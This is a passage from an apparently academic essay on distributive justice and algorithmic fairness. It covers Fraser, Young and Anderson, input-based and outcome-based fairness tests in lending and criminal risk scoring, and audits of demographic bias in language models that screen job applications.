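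Fraser combines this distinction with another, between redistribution and recognition, each of which can take either form. Redistribution is her remedy for economic injustice, such as low pay for the work that women mostly do, and recognition is her remedy for cultural injustice, such as contempt for anything associated with women. By redistribution she means any restructuring of the economy, including changes in who does which work, so it covers far more than shifting loans or college places between groups.

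| | Affirmative | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Redistribution** | Welfare payments; affirmative action in existing jobs | Full employment, a large public sector, an end to the gender division of labour |
| **Recognition** | Raising the standing of femininity or of gay identity | Unsettling the categories of gender and sexuality themselves |

Women and people of colour suffer from both economic and cultural injustice, and Fraser thinks this creates a dilemma. For women, a radical economic remedy would abolish the division of labour that makes gender matter, whereas the usual cultural remedy celebrates women's distinctiveness. Feminists therefore seem to have to erase gender difference and affirm it at the same time. Fraser thinks they come closest to escaping the dilemma by choosing the transformative form of both remedies.

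Fraser's case against affirmative redistribution bears directly on redistributive fairness, because her main example is affirmative action, which secures women a fair share of existing jobs and places without changing the nature or number of those positions. In an invented example, suppose that nursery workers, nearly all of them women, earn £4,000 a year less than technicians with as much training, and a government closes the gap with an annual grant. The pay scales stay the same, so the government has to pay the grant every year. Other taxpayers notice the grants but not the pay scales. Some conclude that a group that always needs more must be deficient, and eventually that it is privileged. Fraser writes that affirmative redistribution can mark its recipients as "inherently deficient and insatiable", so an attempt to correct an economic injustice can create a cultural one. If employers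 raised the pay scale instead, each worker would receive the same £4,000 a year as wages, and hardly anyone would call it aid.

Repetition alone can't explain the stigma, though. Pensioners receive state pensions every month for decades, and few people regard them as deficient. Fraser distinguishes American social insurance, which covers people in stable employment, from means-tested assistance, and she thinks the assistance is what makes the poor a target for hostility. Repeated help seems to stigmatize people mainly when few qualify for it and others can tell who they are.

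An affirmative remedy can sometimes change the causes of an injustice too. Women admitted to law school under a quota may become partners and change how their firms hire. Fraser later allowed for this possibility in *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), her exchange with the philosopher Axel Honneth. She described reforms that look affirmative but set off deeper changes, and gave an unconditional basic income as a possible example, because workers who had one could refuse bad jobs.

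Doing nothing can stigmatize people as well. When a profession has no women in it, some people will take that as evidence that women are unsuited to it. Fraser offers no measurements of which stigma is worse, so she identifies a risk of affirmative redistribution but does not show that institutions should avoid such redistribution. She preferred socialism in the economy and deconstruction in culture. She admitted that both were remote from how most women at the time saw their interests and identities, and these changes would have come too late to help Sandy pay her deposit.

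### The exchange between Young and Fraser

Young (1997), in *Unruly Categories*, accused Fraser of reducing a complicated world to two categories. Fraser had classed exploitation, marginalization and powerlessness as economic, and cultural imperialism and violence as cultural. Young pointed out that her own definition of powerlessness included both a person's place in the division of labour and the lack of respect that goes with it. She also asked why Fraser used "redistribution" for both handing out goods and reorganizing work, when Fraser herself insisted on the difference. But they agreed on the substance, as both thought that providing goods to needy people left the causes of their need in place and sometimes reinforced them.

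Their real dispute was about recognition. Young argued that most movements seek recognition as a means to material equality. Supporters of African-American schools, for example, expect the schools to give pupils the skills and confidence to deal with white society. She thought Fraser's dilemma was largely a product of Fraser's categories. Young granted that feminists face a difficult choice over whether employers should take account of who looks after children. But she observed that both options are redistributive, so the choice can't be a conflict between redistribution and recognition. The pregnancy disputes support her view, since neither side was asking employers to celebrate pregnancy.

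In *A Rejoinder to Iris Young*, Fraser replied that redistribution and recognition were two perspectives from which to examine any institution, and that she had never assigned institutions to one or the other. She also insisted that the political split between the two was real, citing a march of a million Black men on Washington that made no economic demands. She added that if activists hope recognition will bring economic change, someone still has to ask whether it will.

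This last point holds even if Young was right about the categories. A school's supporters, for example, may be mistaken about how it affects its pupils' earnings. Otherwise, Fraser and Young were closer than their tone suggested. Judith Butler also criticized Fraser, for treating gay and lesbian politics as mainly cultural. But Jacinda Swanson observes in *Recognition and Redistribution* that Fraser, Young and Butler agree that justice cannot be reduced to one thing.

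Fraser later revised her theory. In her Tanner Lectures (1996), she proposed a single standard for claims of both kinds, parity of participation, which requires social arrangements to let all adults deal with one another as peers. In *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), she stopped tying recognition to praise for a group's identity and asked instead whether institutions followed standards that made some people less than full participants. In 1995 she had dealt with citizenship and political participation in a footnote, as matters that one could analyse as either economic or cultural, and Young had objected. In a 2005 essay, reprinted in *Fortunes of Feminism*, Fraser added representation as a third dimension of justice. It concerns who has a voice in decisions, and whether the boundaries of a political community shut out people whom its decisions affect.

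### Anderson and the luck egalitarians

In *What is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) criticises luck egalitarianism and suggests that it embarrasses egalitarians. Luck egalitarianism is the view that justice compensates people for unchosen bad luck and leaves them with the results of their own choices. On this view, someone born blind has a claim to compensation, but a gambler who loses his savings does not.

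Anderson thought the theory was cruel to people who choose badly. If an uninsured driver causes a crash through an illegal turn, a strict luck egalitarian has no reason of justice to stop the ambulance crew from leaving him by the road. The theory could also fail women who give up paid work to look after a child or a parent. Under it, their poverty is their own responsibility because they chose to do this work, even though everyone else relies on somebody doing it. She also thought the theory insulted the people it did help. She imagined a State Equality Board sending cheques to ugly and untalented people, with letters expressing regret that nobody wants their company or their labour.

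Anderson thinks the point of equality is to end oppression, and she took her account of oppression largely from Young. Her alternative, democratic equality, concerns how people stand towards one another. It entitles everyone, throughout life, to whatever they need to function as a human being, as a participant in the economy and as a citizen, however they came to lack it. This requires plenty of redistribution, but only as a means to equal standing. Once everyone can live as an equal, Anderson accepts differences in income as long as the rich can't use them to dominate others. Course notes from Pomona College raise the case of people who can't live as social equals even with health care, such as those with terminal conditions. The notes suggest that she could appeal to humanitarian reasons for helping them, in which case equality would not be the only reason to help people.

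Richard Arneson (1999), a luck egalitarian, replied within months and published a version in *Ethics* as *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000). His best reply was to drop the idea that fault cancels a claim. On his version, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and more if the recipient is not substantially responsible for being badly off. The driver's responsibility therefore weakens his claim but doesn't cancel it, and since he could die, the ambulance crew should help him. The woman caring for her parent is badly off and has done nothing blameworthy, so her claim is strong. The insulting letters are also easy to avoid, because a government can pay someone a disability benefit on the grounds that life has been unfair to them without writing to tell them so.

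Luck egalitarians can also object to Anderson's view. Suppose two women can both vote, work and appear in public without shame, but one earns ten times as much because she was born with a rarer talent. Anderson sees no injustice if the richer woman doesn't dominate the poorer one, but a luck egalitarian does, because neither woman did anything to deserve her talent. Arneson's version of luck egalitarianism seems to answer the charge of cruelty, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a difference between two people can be unjust when neither has any power over the other.

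Luck egalitarianism supports groups with a history of exclusion on a more individual basis than Costanza-Chock's quotas do. It holds that people should be compensated for disadvantages that follow from their sex, race or parents, because nobody chooses these. A man whose parents were poor therefore has the same kind of claim as a woman disadvantaged by her sex, while a rich woman may have a weak one.

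### One lender's scoring rule

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income, savings and years of unbroken employment, and lends to everyone who scores at least 600. Women reach 600 less often than men, mainly because more of them have stopped work to look after children.

The bank could change the distribution by lending to women who score 570. This is affirmative redistribution, and Fraser would expect the bank to have to repeat it for next year's applicants and other customers to see the women as getting special treatment. A luck egalitarian would instead favour applicants whose scores were low through no fault of their own, including some men.

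Fraser's idea of recognition leads to a different standard of merit, under which a bank would have to justify treating an unbroken career as a sign of reliability. If people who have taken time off to care for someone repay as well as anyone else, the bank has mistaken a typical man's career for good character and can drop the input. If they repay less often, perhaps because their pay never recovered, the input helps predict repayment and the bank has a commercial reason to keep it.

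Young would want the people the bank scores to have a say in choosing the inputs, and Fraser's idea of representation supports the same demand. Anderson would want to know what the loan was for, because a refusal that keeps someone from renting a home threatens her standing as an equal, while a refusal to finance a second car doesn't. Anderson could accept different approval rates for men and women if everyone could get essential loans without having to give a humiliating account of their misfortunes.

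Fraser would look for a transformative remedy outside the bank, in childcare, nursery pay and the price of housing, and some of the remedy does lie there. A bank can't change these on its own, but on Young's account it shares responsibility for changing them with employers, legislators and the applicants themselves. Its share is larger than most because it has more influence than they do and profits from the current housing market.

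## How is equal treatment of inputs tested, and what do the tests miss?

A bank that scores applicants on income, savings and unbroken employment can truthfully say that it never asks their sex. In 2019, a man complained that his credit line on the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, was twenty times higher than his wife's. Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Talia Gillis, in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), uses this reply as an example of the widespread habit among lenders and lawyers of looking for discrimination in a decision's inputs. New York's financial regulator went further and compared the results of nearly 400,000 applicants before reporting, in 2021, that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

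### Leaving the attribute out

The simplest test is to check that the protected attribute isn't on the list of inputs. A lender can document which data its software received, but nobody can show that a person making the decision ignored an attribute she could see. Gillis considers this the real attraction of the approach.

Blindness can lead to bad decisions even when no input reveals the attribute, because the same input can mean different things in different groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues. In one minority, the most talented people go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of each field. In finance, 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority are talented;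 in engineering, 40% of the majority and 85% of the minority are. An employer who cannot see group membership estimates a 75% chance of talent for everyone in finance (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30) and 44.5% for every engineer. If the employer hires everyone above 50%, it hires the minority's less talented members and rejects its most talented.

This employer has treated equal inputs equally, but it has made a worse choice than it would have with one more fact. The mistake harms talented members of the minority.

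### Swapping the attribute

Paired tests check for invariance by changing the attribute and leaving the rest of the file alone. Economists used them on human employers long before auditors used them on software. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.7% of applicants with typically white names and 6.5% of those with typically Black ones. An auditor of software can submit the same file twice with only the attribute changed, while a human employer would have found two otherwise identical résumés odd.

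Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The system recommends only the man in 60 pairs and only the woman in 30, and gives both the same answer in the other 910. The recommendation rate is 3 percentage points higher for men. McNemar's test, the usual way to check whether chance could explain such a gap, uses only the 90 pairs with different answers and computes (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10. If the system were equally likely to favor the man or the woman in those pairs, a value at least that high would occur fewer than two times in a thousand.

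If the split had been 45 and 45, the two rates would have been identical, and an auditor who looked only at averages would have passed the system. But the result would still have depended on the applicant's sex in 90 pairs. Invariance for every applicant is much stricter than invariance on average. Some systems also give different answers to the same file on different days, so a careful auditor also submits identical files to measure how much of the disagreement is noise.

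Paired tests have a practical advantage for small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that the usual comparisons of outcomes often raise false alarms about small intersectional groups, because a few cases can change the result, and that fixed thresholds miss real gaps in large groups. His own method gives no verdict when there is too little data. Moore's case against Hughes Helicopters failed on data this sparse. In a paired test, an auditor with access to the software can write as many files for Black women as she needs.

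The test doesn't specify what else must change when the attribute changes. Matt Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out a procedure for deciding this. The auditor draws a diagram of causes, works out from a person's actual record the background factors *u* that the attribute did not influence, changes the attribute, and recalculates everything that depends on it. The system passes if it gives the recalculated file, x(a′, u), the same result as the real one. In their example, law school applicants' grades and test scores depend on race, sex and an unobserved factor they call knowledge. They estimate knowledge and predict from it alone.

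If race lowered an applicant's test score through a bad school, the file recalculated for a different race has a higher score, and the system must treat her as though she had earned it. If the auditor's causal diagram has no arrow from race to the test score, the score stays the same, and the test again only changes the race marked on the form. Auditors can seldom tell from the data which diagram is right, so one honest auditor can pass a system that another fails.

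### Dwork's condition

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues tried to state the principle of treating like people alike as one mathematical condition, now usually called individual fairness. A system M gives each person x a set of probabilities over possible results, for example a 70% chance of a loan. Let D measure the distance between two people's probabilities, and d how different the two people are for the task. The condition is that D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people.

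For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between two people's chances of a yes. Suppose the bank that lends to everyone who scores at least 600, and to nobody below, measures the distance between two applicants as the gap in their scores divided by 100. Applicants with 599 and 600 are 0.01 apart, but their chances differ by 1, so the bank breaks the condition badly. To comply, it would have to raise the chance of approval gradually over at least 100 points, say from 0% at 550 to 100% at 650. Someone with 570 would then have a 20% chance and someone with 600 a 50% chance. Few banks would approve loans by lottery, but a bank could get a similar effect by varying the interest rate instead.

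The condition sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, so a bank that refused everybody would satisfy it. Wu and colleagues take this objection from the philosopher Will Fleisher, and Fredman's example of Jackson's closed swimming pools also illustrates it. Dwork and colleagues partly answer it by letting the decision-maker pursue its own goal, such as profit, as far as the condition allows. A bank that wants profit won't refuse everyone, but an institution with other goals could do so and still satisfy the condition.

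Most of the moral judgement lies in choosing d, the measure of how similar two people are for the decision at hand. Dwork and colleagues take d as given, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it and that the public might debate it. For example, a man might score 600 and a woman 570 because she spent three years at home with a child. Whether they count as similar depends on d.

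- If d is the gap in scores, they are 0.3 apart, and the bank may give her a chance 30 points lower than his.
- If d compares how reliably they will repay, and people who have taken such breaks repay as well as anyone, the distance is zero and the bank must treat them alike.
- If d compares what they would have scored had men and women shared childcare equally, the distance may again be zero, and the bank must treat them alike even if she really is less likely to repay.

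A believer in equal treatment could choose the first or second, while the third is redistribution. All three satisfy the same formula, so someone can say that a system meets the condition without saying which conception of fairness it follows. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler et al., 2016) explains why evidence alone can't settle the choice. Nobody observes the underlying qualities directly, so someone has to assume either that the records reflect real differences between groups or that the groups are basically alike and the records distort them.

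Auditors often avoid the debate by letting a program compute the distance d. Wu and colleagues describe a common version, which compares each person's result with the average result of the *k* people whose non-sensitive inputs are closest to theirs. This method accepts the records as they are. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, gives a reason to be suspicious of that, drawing on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva. He uses "abstract liberalism" to mean applying the same policy to everyone while ignoring the history of who was shut out. The term describes how people argue, so it can't show that any particular measure of distance is wrong. But it fits when everybody treats a measure as neutral even though nobody chose it.

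Dwork and colleagues did not expect their condition to be sufficient on its own. For groups that are far apart under the metric d, they describe a "fair affirmative action" that keeps the condition within each group and relaxes it between groups.

### What a mortgage file gives away

Gillis thinks that machine learning has made inspecting inputs useless, and she simulated a lender to show it. Her data come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey of mortgage applications made in 1990, which recorded some 40 facts about each of about 3,000 applicants. The records don't show who later defaulted, so she fitted a model that excluded race to the lenders' decisions to approve or reject, scaled it to match known default rates, and drew simulated defaults from the resulting probabilities. For her simulated lender, she trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees,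 on 2,000 applicants and studied its predictions for another 2,000.

She first tried to predict protected attributes from the rest of the file. She measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen married applicant, for instance, above a randomly chosen unmarried one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. She got 0.90 for marital status and 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median. A lender that deletes both columns therefore still has most of their information in the remaining data.

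Next she removed race and the ten inputs most closely correlated with it. The gap in predicted risk between the median white and the median minority applicant shrank but did not close. Some of the shrinkage occurred only because a model with fewer inputs gives everyone more similar predictions.

Gillis also argues that the obvious proxies may be the wrong ones to worry about. She writes that ordinary mortgage inputs identify Black applicants better than zip codes do, but the AUC she reports is higher for zip codes (0.86) than for the mortgage inputs (0.79). The ordinary inputs still reveal a good deal about race.

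A stricter policy would allow only inputs that a regulator has approved. In her simulation, a short list of traditional inputs made predictions less accurate. Such a policy could also hurt people whom lenders already overlook. In 2010, 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had one that was too sparse or too old to score. Records of rent payments might help some of them. The US consumer finance regulator reported in 2019 that one lender's model, built on unconventional data, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average.

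The gap in predictions in the experiment with the ten proxies is not evidence that the lender's software reconstructed anyone's race. The simulated defaults came from a model that did not include race, so race itself could not have improved the predictions once the software had the other facts. White and minority applicants may have differed in the debts and incomes that remained in the data. Even if software can reconstruct an attribute, it may not use it. Gillis partly allows for this. She says that where race matters only as a rough guide to wealth, better data on wealth make race of little use to the software. But age can matter in itself, because an old borrower may die before repaying, so more data will only help the software infer age, which the lender must legally ignore.

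Gillis proposes testing results instead. Before a lender uses a pricing rule, a regulator would run it on a set of hypothetical borrowers and check whether similarly situated people pay the same, and whether the gaps between groups are wider than under the lender's old method. Someone has to decide which characteristics make borrowers similarly situated, and the more characteristics they include, the more of any gap those characteristics explain away. Gillis says this is a normative question. It is the same choice as the choice of d, so her test also depends on a list of acceptable inputs, which the regulator now draws up.

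### Neutralising an input

Some scholars would keep proxies in the model but remove the weight they gain by standing in for sex, rather than delete them. Suppose that default risk is α + βx + γa, where x is years of unbroken employment and a is 1 for women and 0 for men. If the lender leaves out a, an ordinary regression gives x a weight of β + γδ, where δ is how much a tends to change with each extra year of x. The γδ part comes from x standing in for sex. If the lender includes a while training the model, the regression can estimate β and γ separately. The lender then enters the same value of a for every applicant, so their scores differ only through βx. Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie proposed a method like this in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020).

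Gillis tested the idea in *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (2024), using the mortgage data and a set of German credit records. Her lender used the lasso, a regression method that drops inputs that add little to the prediction. Whether the lasso kept race or sex, and how much weight it gave them, varied between models. When the lender then entered the same value for race or sex for everyone, those variations led to noticeably different results and different gaps between groups.

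When inputs overlap heavily, many combinations of β and γ predict about equally well, so a program designed only to predict well won't necessarily find the one that isolates the effect of sex. This problem should be smaller for a plain regression with a few inputs and plenty of data. Even then, neutralising removes only the part of x's weight that was due to sex. If women have fewer unbroken years and those years really do predict repayment, women will still score lower.

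### Scrutinising inputs one at a time

Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2021) defend the approach that Gillis rejects. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, they propose an Input Accountability Test and illustrate it with the Alabama prison guards of Dothard v. Rawlinson. The employer first names a legitimate target, here strength, and then regresses each input on it. For height, the equation is height = a + b × strength + e, where e is the part of a person's height that strength doesn't explain. If e is correlated with sex, the employer may not use height.

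Say a man and a woman can lift the same weight, and people of that strength are 170 cm tall on average. He is 176 cm and she is 164 cm, so e is +6 for him and −6 for her. If equally strong men and women generally differ like this, a height rule penalises women for something unrelated to the job, so height fails the equal-treatment test. Strength measured directly passes, even though fewer women than men will meet a strength requirement. Williams wanted this result from the case. The bank's input of unbroken employment would fail in the same way if women had shorter records than men who were equally able to repay.

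Bartlett and colleagues call their test legally workable because American courts already ask employers to show that a requirement they set is related to the job. They argue that adjusting results by group may itself be unlawful. Gillis replies that hardly any input would pass. Income and credit scores measure the ability to repay imperfectly, and their errors probably correlate with race, so a strict reading might end individual pricing of loans. She also doubts that anyone can specify the true causes of repayment. For example, studies of small loans in poor countries suggest that people repay more reliably when they do so in public, which a standard financial model would leave out.

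The target can also be hard to measure. A guard's strength can be tested quickly, but a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent money to. If it has turned down most applicants from some group, it has little repayment data from that group to check its inputs against.

The test seems right for an employer with five inputs and a target it can measure, and close to useless for a lender with thousands of inputs. In both cases it addresses only bad measurement. If a woman's income is low because employers underpay women, but accurately reflects her ability to repay, the bank can refuse her and still pass the test. Bartlett and colleagues would not consider this a defect, because they aimed to prevent decision-makers from penalising otherwise qualified people.

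### Women's risk of reoffending

Courts in many American states use scores that predict whether a defendant or prisoner will be arrested again. Women are arrested again less often than men with similar records. In *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning*, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues (2016) found that the federal probation officers' instrument overestimated women's likelihood of arrest because it had been built from data on men and women together. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel (2018) report that among people in Broward County, Florida, who scored seven out of ten on COMPAS, a commercial score, more than 60% of the men reoffended, but fewer than 50% of the women.

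A risk score that ignores sex averages over everyone with the same record, and most people with criminal records are men, so it mostly reflects men's risk. Suppose a judge detains anyone whose risk exceeds 55% and reads a score of seven as "about 60%". The judge will then detain women who score seven even though their risk is below 55%. These women are treated the same as men with the same inputs but worse than men with the same risk. Race-blind models of diabetes risk raise a similar problem.

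The litigators of the 1970s objected to judging a woman by the average for her sex, and a male defendant can make the same argument. If the risk score takes sex into account, he scores higher than a woman with an identical record because of what other men have done. Eric Loomis made a similar complaint in Wisconsin, and in 2016 the state's supreme court rejected it on the grounds that including sex made the score more accurate.

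Adjusting the score for sex makes it more accurate but breaks equal treatment of inputs, even though nobody in this dispute is trying to make up for past exclusion. Someone who dislikes both adjusting for sex and ignoring it can look for the facts that explain the difference in risk between men and women, perhaps who a person lives with or what drew them into crime, and put those in the score instead. Until the courts record such facts, they have to choose between treating people with the same file alike and treating people with the same risk alike.

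### Testing a model's explanations

A system can approve men and women at the same rate and still use their inputs differently. One input may raise men's scores while another lowers them by the same amount. Ferrara argues that a model treats groups equally only if its internal logic doesn't depend on group membership, either directly or through proxies. In his test, an auditor first computes Shapley values, which divide an applicant's score among the inputs. The value for income is the average change in the score when income is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. The auditor then trains a second model, the inspector, to predict the protected attribute from these values alone. If the inspector does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently.

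In a simple additive score, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average, w(x − x̄). If income adds 10 points to the typical man's score and subtracts 10 from the typical woman's, while savings do the reverse, the average scores are equal, and approval rates may be too. The bank still fails the test, because high income and low savings point to a man, so the inspector can easily predict sex from these values.

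But this bank used the same weights for everyone and never saw anyone's sex, so by any ordinary reading it treated equal inputs equally. The inspector has found that male and female applicants have different finances and that the bank considers finances, which does not show that it treated equal inputs unequally.

A model can pass Ferrara's test of equal treatment only if it also satisfies statistical parity, a requirement about outcomes that supporters of redistribution often favour. An applicant's Shapley values add up to her score minus the average score, so if nothing in the values distinguishes men from women, nothing in the scores can either. Men's and women's scores must then have the same distribution, and any threshold will approve equal shares of both, as statistical parity requires. If a lender's applicants differ by sex in every useful input, its model could hardly pass the test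 and still predict defaults.

The values are more useful for diagnosis, because they show which inputs carry a difference between groups into the score. Someone can then ask whether each of those inputs is justified. Ferrara's thesis contains another method for rankings that is closer to the usual idea of equal treatment. It removes what the task-relevant characteristics explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then checks whether the two are still associated. Someone has to decide which characteristics are relevant, as with Gillis's similarly situated borrowers.

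### Language models that read applications

Employers have begun to use language models to assess applications, and these models have no list of inputs for an auditor to read. A first name, a women's college or a mention of a Black students' society is part of the text. Auditors therefore test equal treatment mainly by swapping names, and the results have surprised people who expected software to repeat the pattern found in the 2004 résumé study.

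Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with several open ones. In bare, artificial test prompts, an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12%. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because the models could infer race from a candidate's college. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

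Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias by finding the patterns of activity inside the models that went with race and sex, and neutralising them while the models ran. This brought the gaps below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The method resembles the neutralising of inputs in lending, but they judged it by the remaining gaps, so it didn't depend on having the right weight for race.

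Other audits have found partly similar results. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, with a man's name on one CV and a woman's on the other, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so the order of the CVs affected the choice more than the candidate's sex.

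Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés. Women scored higher than men with the same qualifications, but Black men scored lower than white men. An auditor who compared only all Black with all white candidates could have missed this, much as Crenshaw would have predicted. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a different pattern in models that rank résumés by how well the text matches a job description. These models favoured white-sounding names in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%.

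The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and on how the employer sets the task. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so an employer would have to repeat the test with the model and prompts it uses.

Under equal treatment of inputs, a preference for women is as much a failure as a preference for men. Even supporters of redistribution have reason to hesitate before welcoming such a preference. Costanza-Chock wanted designers to begin by deciding what distribution of places would be just. Nobody at these companies decided that women should have an advantage in 70 occupations, some of which women already dominate, and nobody can say which exclusion that advantage makes up for.

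### Should a model notice groups?

The hiring audits all assume that a good model gives the same answer whatever the name. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a model should sometimes give different answers for different groups. For example, American law on compulsory military service has applied to men and not to women, and a model that denies this is wrong. The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of each set and alike in the other half. Four sets test facts, such as the law on the draft, and four test values, including questions about stereotypes, cultural appropriation and which groups deserve help to enter an occupation.

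Two scores summarise the answers. Let A be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 on which the model should single out a group, on which it picks the right one. Let W be the number of questions on which it singles out a group when it should treat both alike. Difference awareness is A/1,000, and contextual awareness is A/(A + W). A model that always answered "treat them the same" would get 0 for difference awareness. A model that always singled out a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would get 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

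Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored almost perfectly on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 for difference awareness. Prompts telling a model to avoid bias could lower this score, apparently because they led the model to ignore group differences.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) offered another explanation for low scores. They suspect that models can detect when groups differ but default to equal treatment because it is easier, as people do when they answer a simple question in place of a hard one. They had ten models, up to the size of GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, say whether a situation called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. They compared this method with four others on the four question sets about values, and it gave the best difference awareness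 in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

The researchers also searched seven of the models for neurons that responded more strongly when the prompt contained one verdict or the other. Switching off the neurons linked to different treatment cut difference awareness by 17% on average. Switching off those linked to equal treatment cut correct answers on the equal-treatment questions by 35%. When the models answered normally, six of the seven leaned towards equal treatment on more than 70% of the questions, which fits the idea that equal treatment is their default. However, the prompts called the two verdicts "Liberty" and "Difference", after John Rawls's two principles of justice, so some of these neurons may respond to the words and not to any idea of fairness.

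The models' first-step verdicts raise a larger doubt. Different treatment was the correct verdict in half the cases, but on the occupations set eight of the ten models chose it more than 96% of the time. The difference awareness score counts only the questions where different treatment is right, so a model that nearly always chooses it can raise its score without telling the cases apart any better. On two of the four sets, the final answers hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave a model the wrong verdict instead of the correct one. They report both results as signs that the shortcut has moved to the first step. The results also weaken their claim that the models had the awareness all along.

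The right answers are also open to dispute. One question asks whether there should be an effort to raise the number of college teachers who are Black, or white, or neither. The keyed answer is "Black", because Black Americans are underrepresented in the job. For sewing machine operators, where the balance is roughly even, the keyed answer is "neither". Someone who knew all the statistics and believed in equal treatment of inputs would answer "neither" both times and get no credit for the first. Wang and colleagues separated questions of value from questions of fact for reasons like this. Zhang and colleagues dropped the factual questions so as not to confuse ignorance with a lack of awareness. That left only the value questions, where a low score can simply mean that the model's answers reflect different values from the key's.

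A model's answers to such questions also do not show how it will treat a CV. GPT-4o was among the models that often failed to single out a group when Wang and colleagues thought they should, but it was also among those that favoured Black and female candidates when Karvonen and Marks changed only the name.

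## Which measures of outcomes express a redistributive aim?

An answer key that singles out Black candidates for college teaching because few college teachers are Black is based on a count of who holds which jobs. Auditors can also judge automated decisions by counting outcomes, without looking at a system's inputs. They need to know each person's group and the system's decision, and most measures also require a record of whether the person had the quality the system predicts. Most measures in use are variants of statistical parity, error-rate parity or calibration. Supporters of redistribution often favour statistical parity, but equal selection rates across groups can redistribute opportunities at one university and correct for bad records at another.

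### Two hundred applicants for 90 places

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 90 places at a university. The university's records, which we assume for now are correct, show 60 of the A applicants and 30 of the B applicants as qualified, so the groups' base rates are 60% and 30%. Let G be an applicant's group. Let Y be 1 if the records show the applicant as qualified and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't.

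Statistical parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. In symbols, P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B), where the bar stands for "among".

Error-rate parity holds when groups A and B have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), is the share of a group's unqualified applicants whom the university admits. The false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G), is the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the university rejects.

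Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s. If 70% of group A applicants with a certain score are qualified, so are 70% of group B applicants with that score. A yes-or-no decision is a score with two values, so calibration requires the share of admitted applicants who are qualified to be the same in both groups, and likewise for rejected applicants.

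A perfect predictor admits the 60 qualified A applicants and the 30 qualified B applicants, filling the 90 places. To satisfy statistical parity, the university has to admit 45 from each group instead. It then turns away 15 qualified A applicants and gives their places to 15 B applicants whom the records show as unqualified.

| | Admit 60 A, 30 B: group A | Admit 60 A, 30 B: group B | Admit 45 each: group A | Admit 45 each: group B |
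|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | 60% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% | 25% (15 of 60) | 0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% (15 of 70) |
| Qualified among the admitted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% (30 of 45) |
| Qualified among the rejected | 0% | 0% | 27% (15 of 55) | 0% |

The perfect predictor satisfies error-rate parity and calibration but admits A applicants at twice the rate of B applicants. Admitting both groups at equal rates satisfies statistical parity but violates the other two measures. If the records are right, this is redistribution in a plain sense, because 15 people with the relevant quality lose places to 15 people without it on account of their group. The table shows the version of equal admissions that turns away the fewest qualified applicants. The university would also satisfy statistical parity if it picked its 45 best A applicants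 and drew 45 B applicants by lot, of whom only 13 or 14 would be qualified.

### Fifteen wrong records

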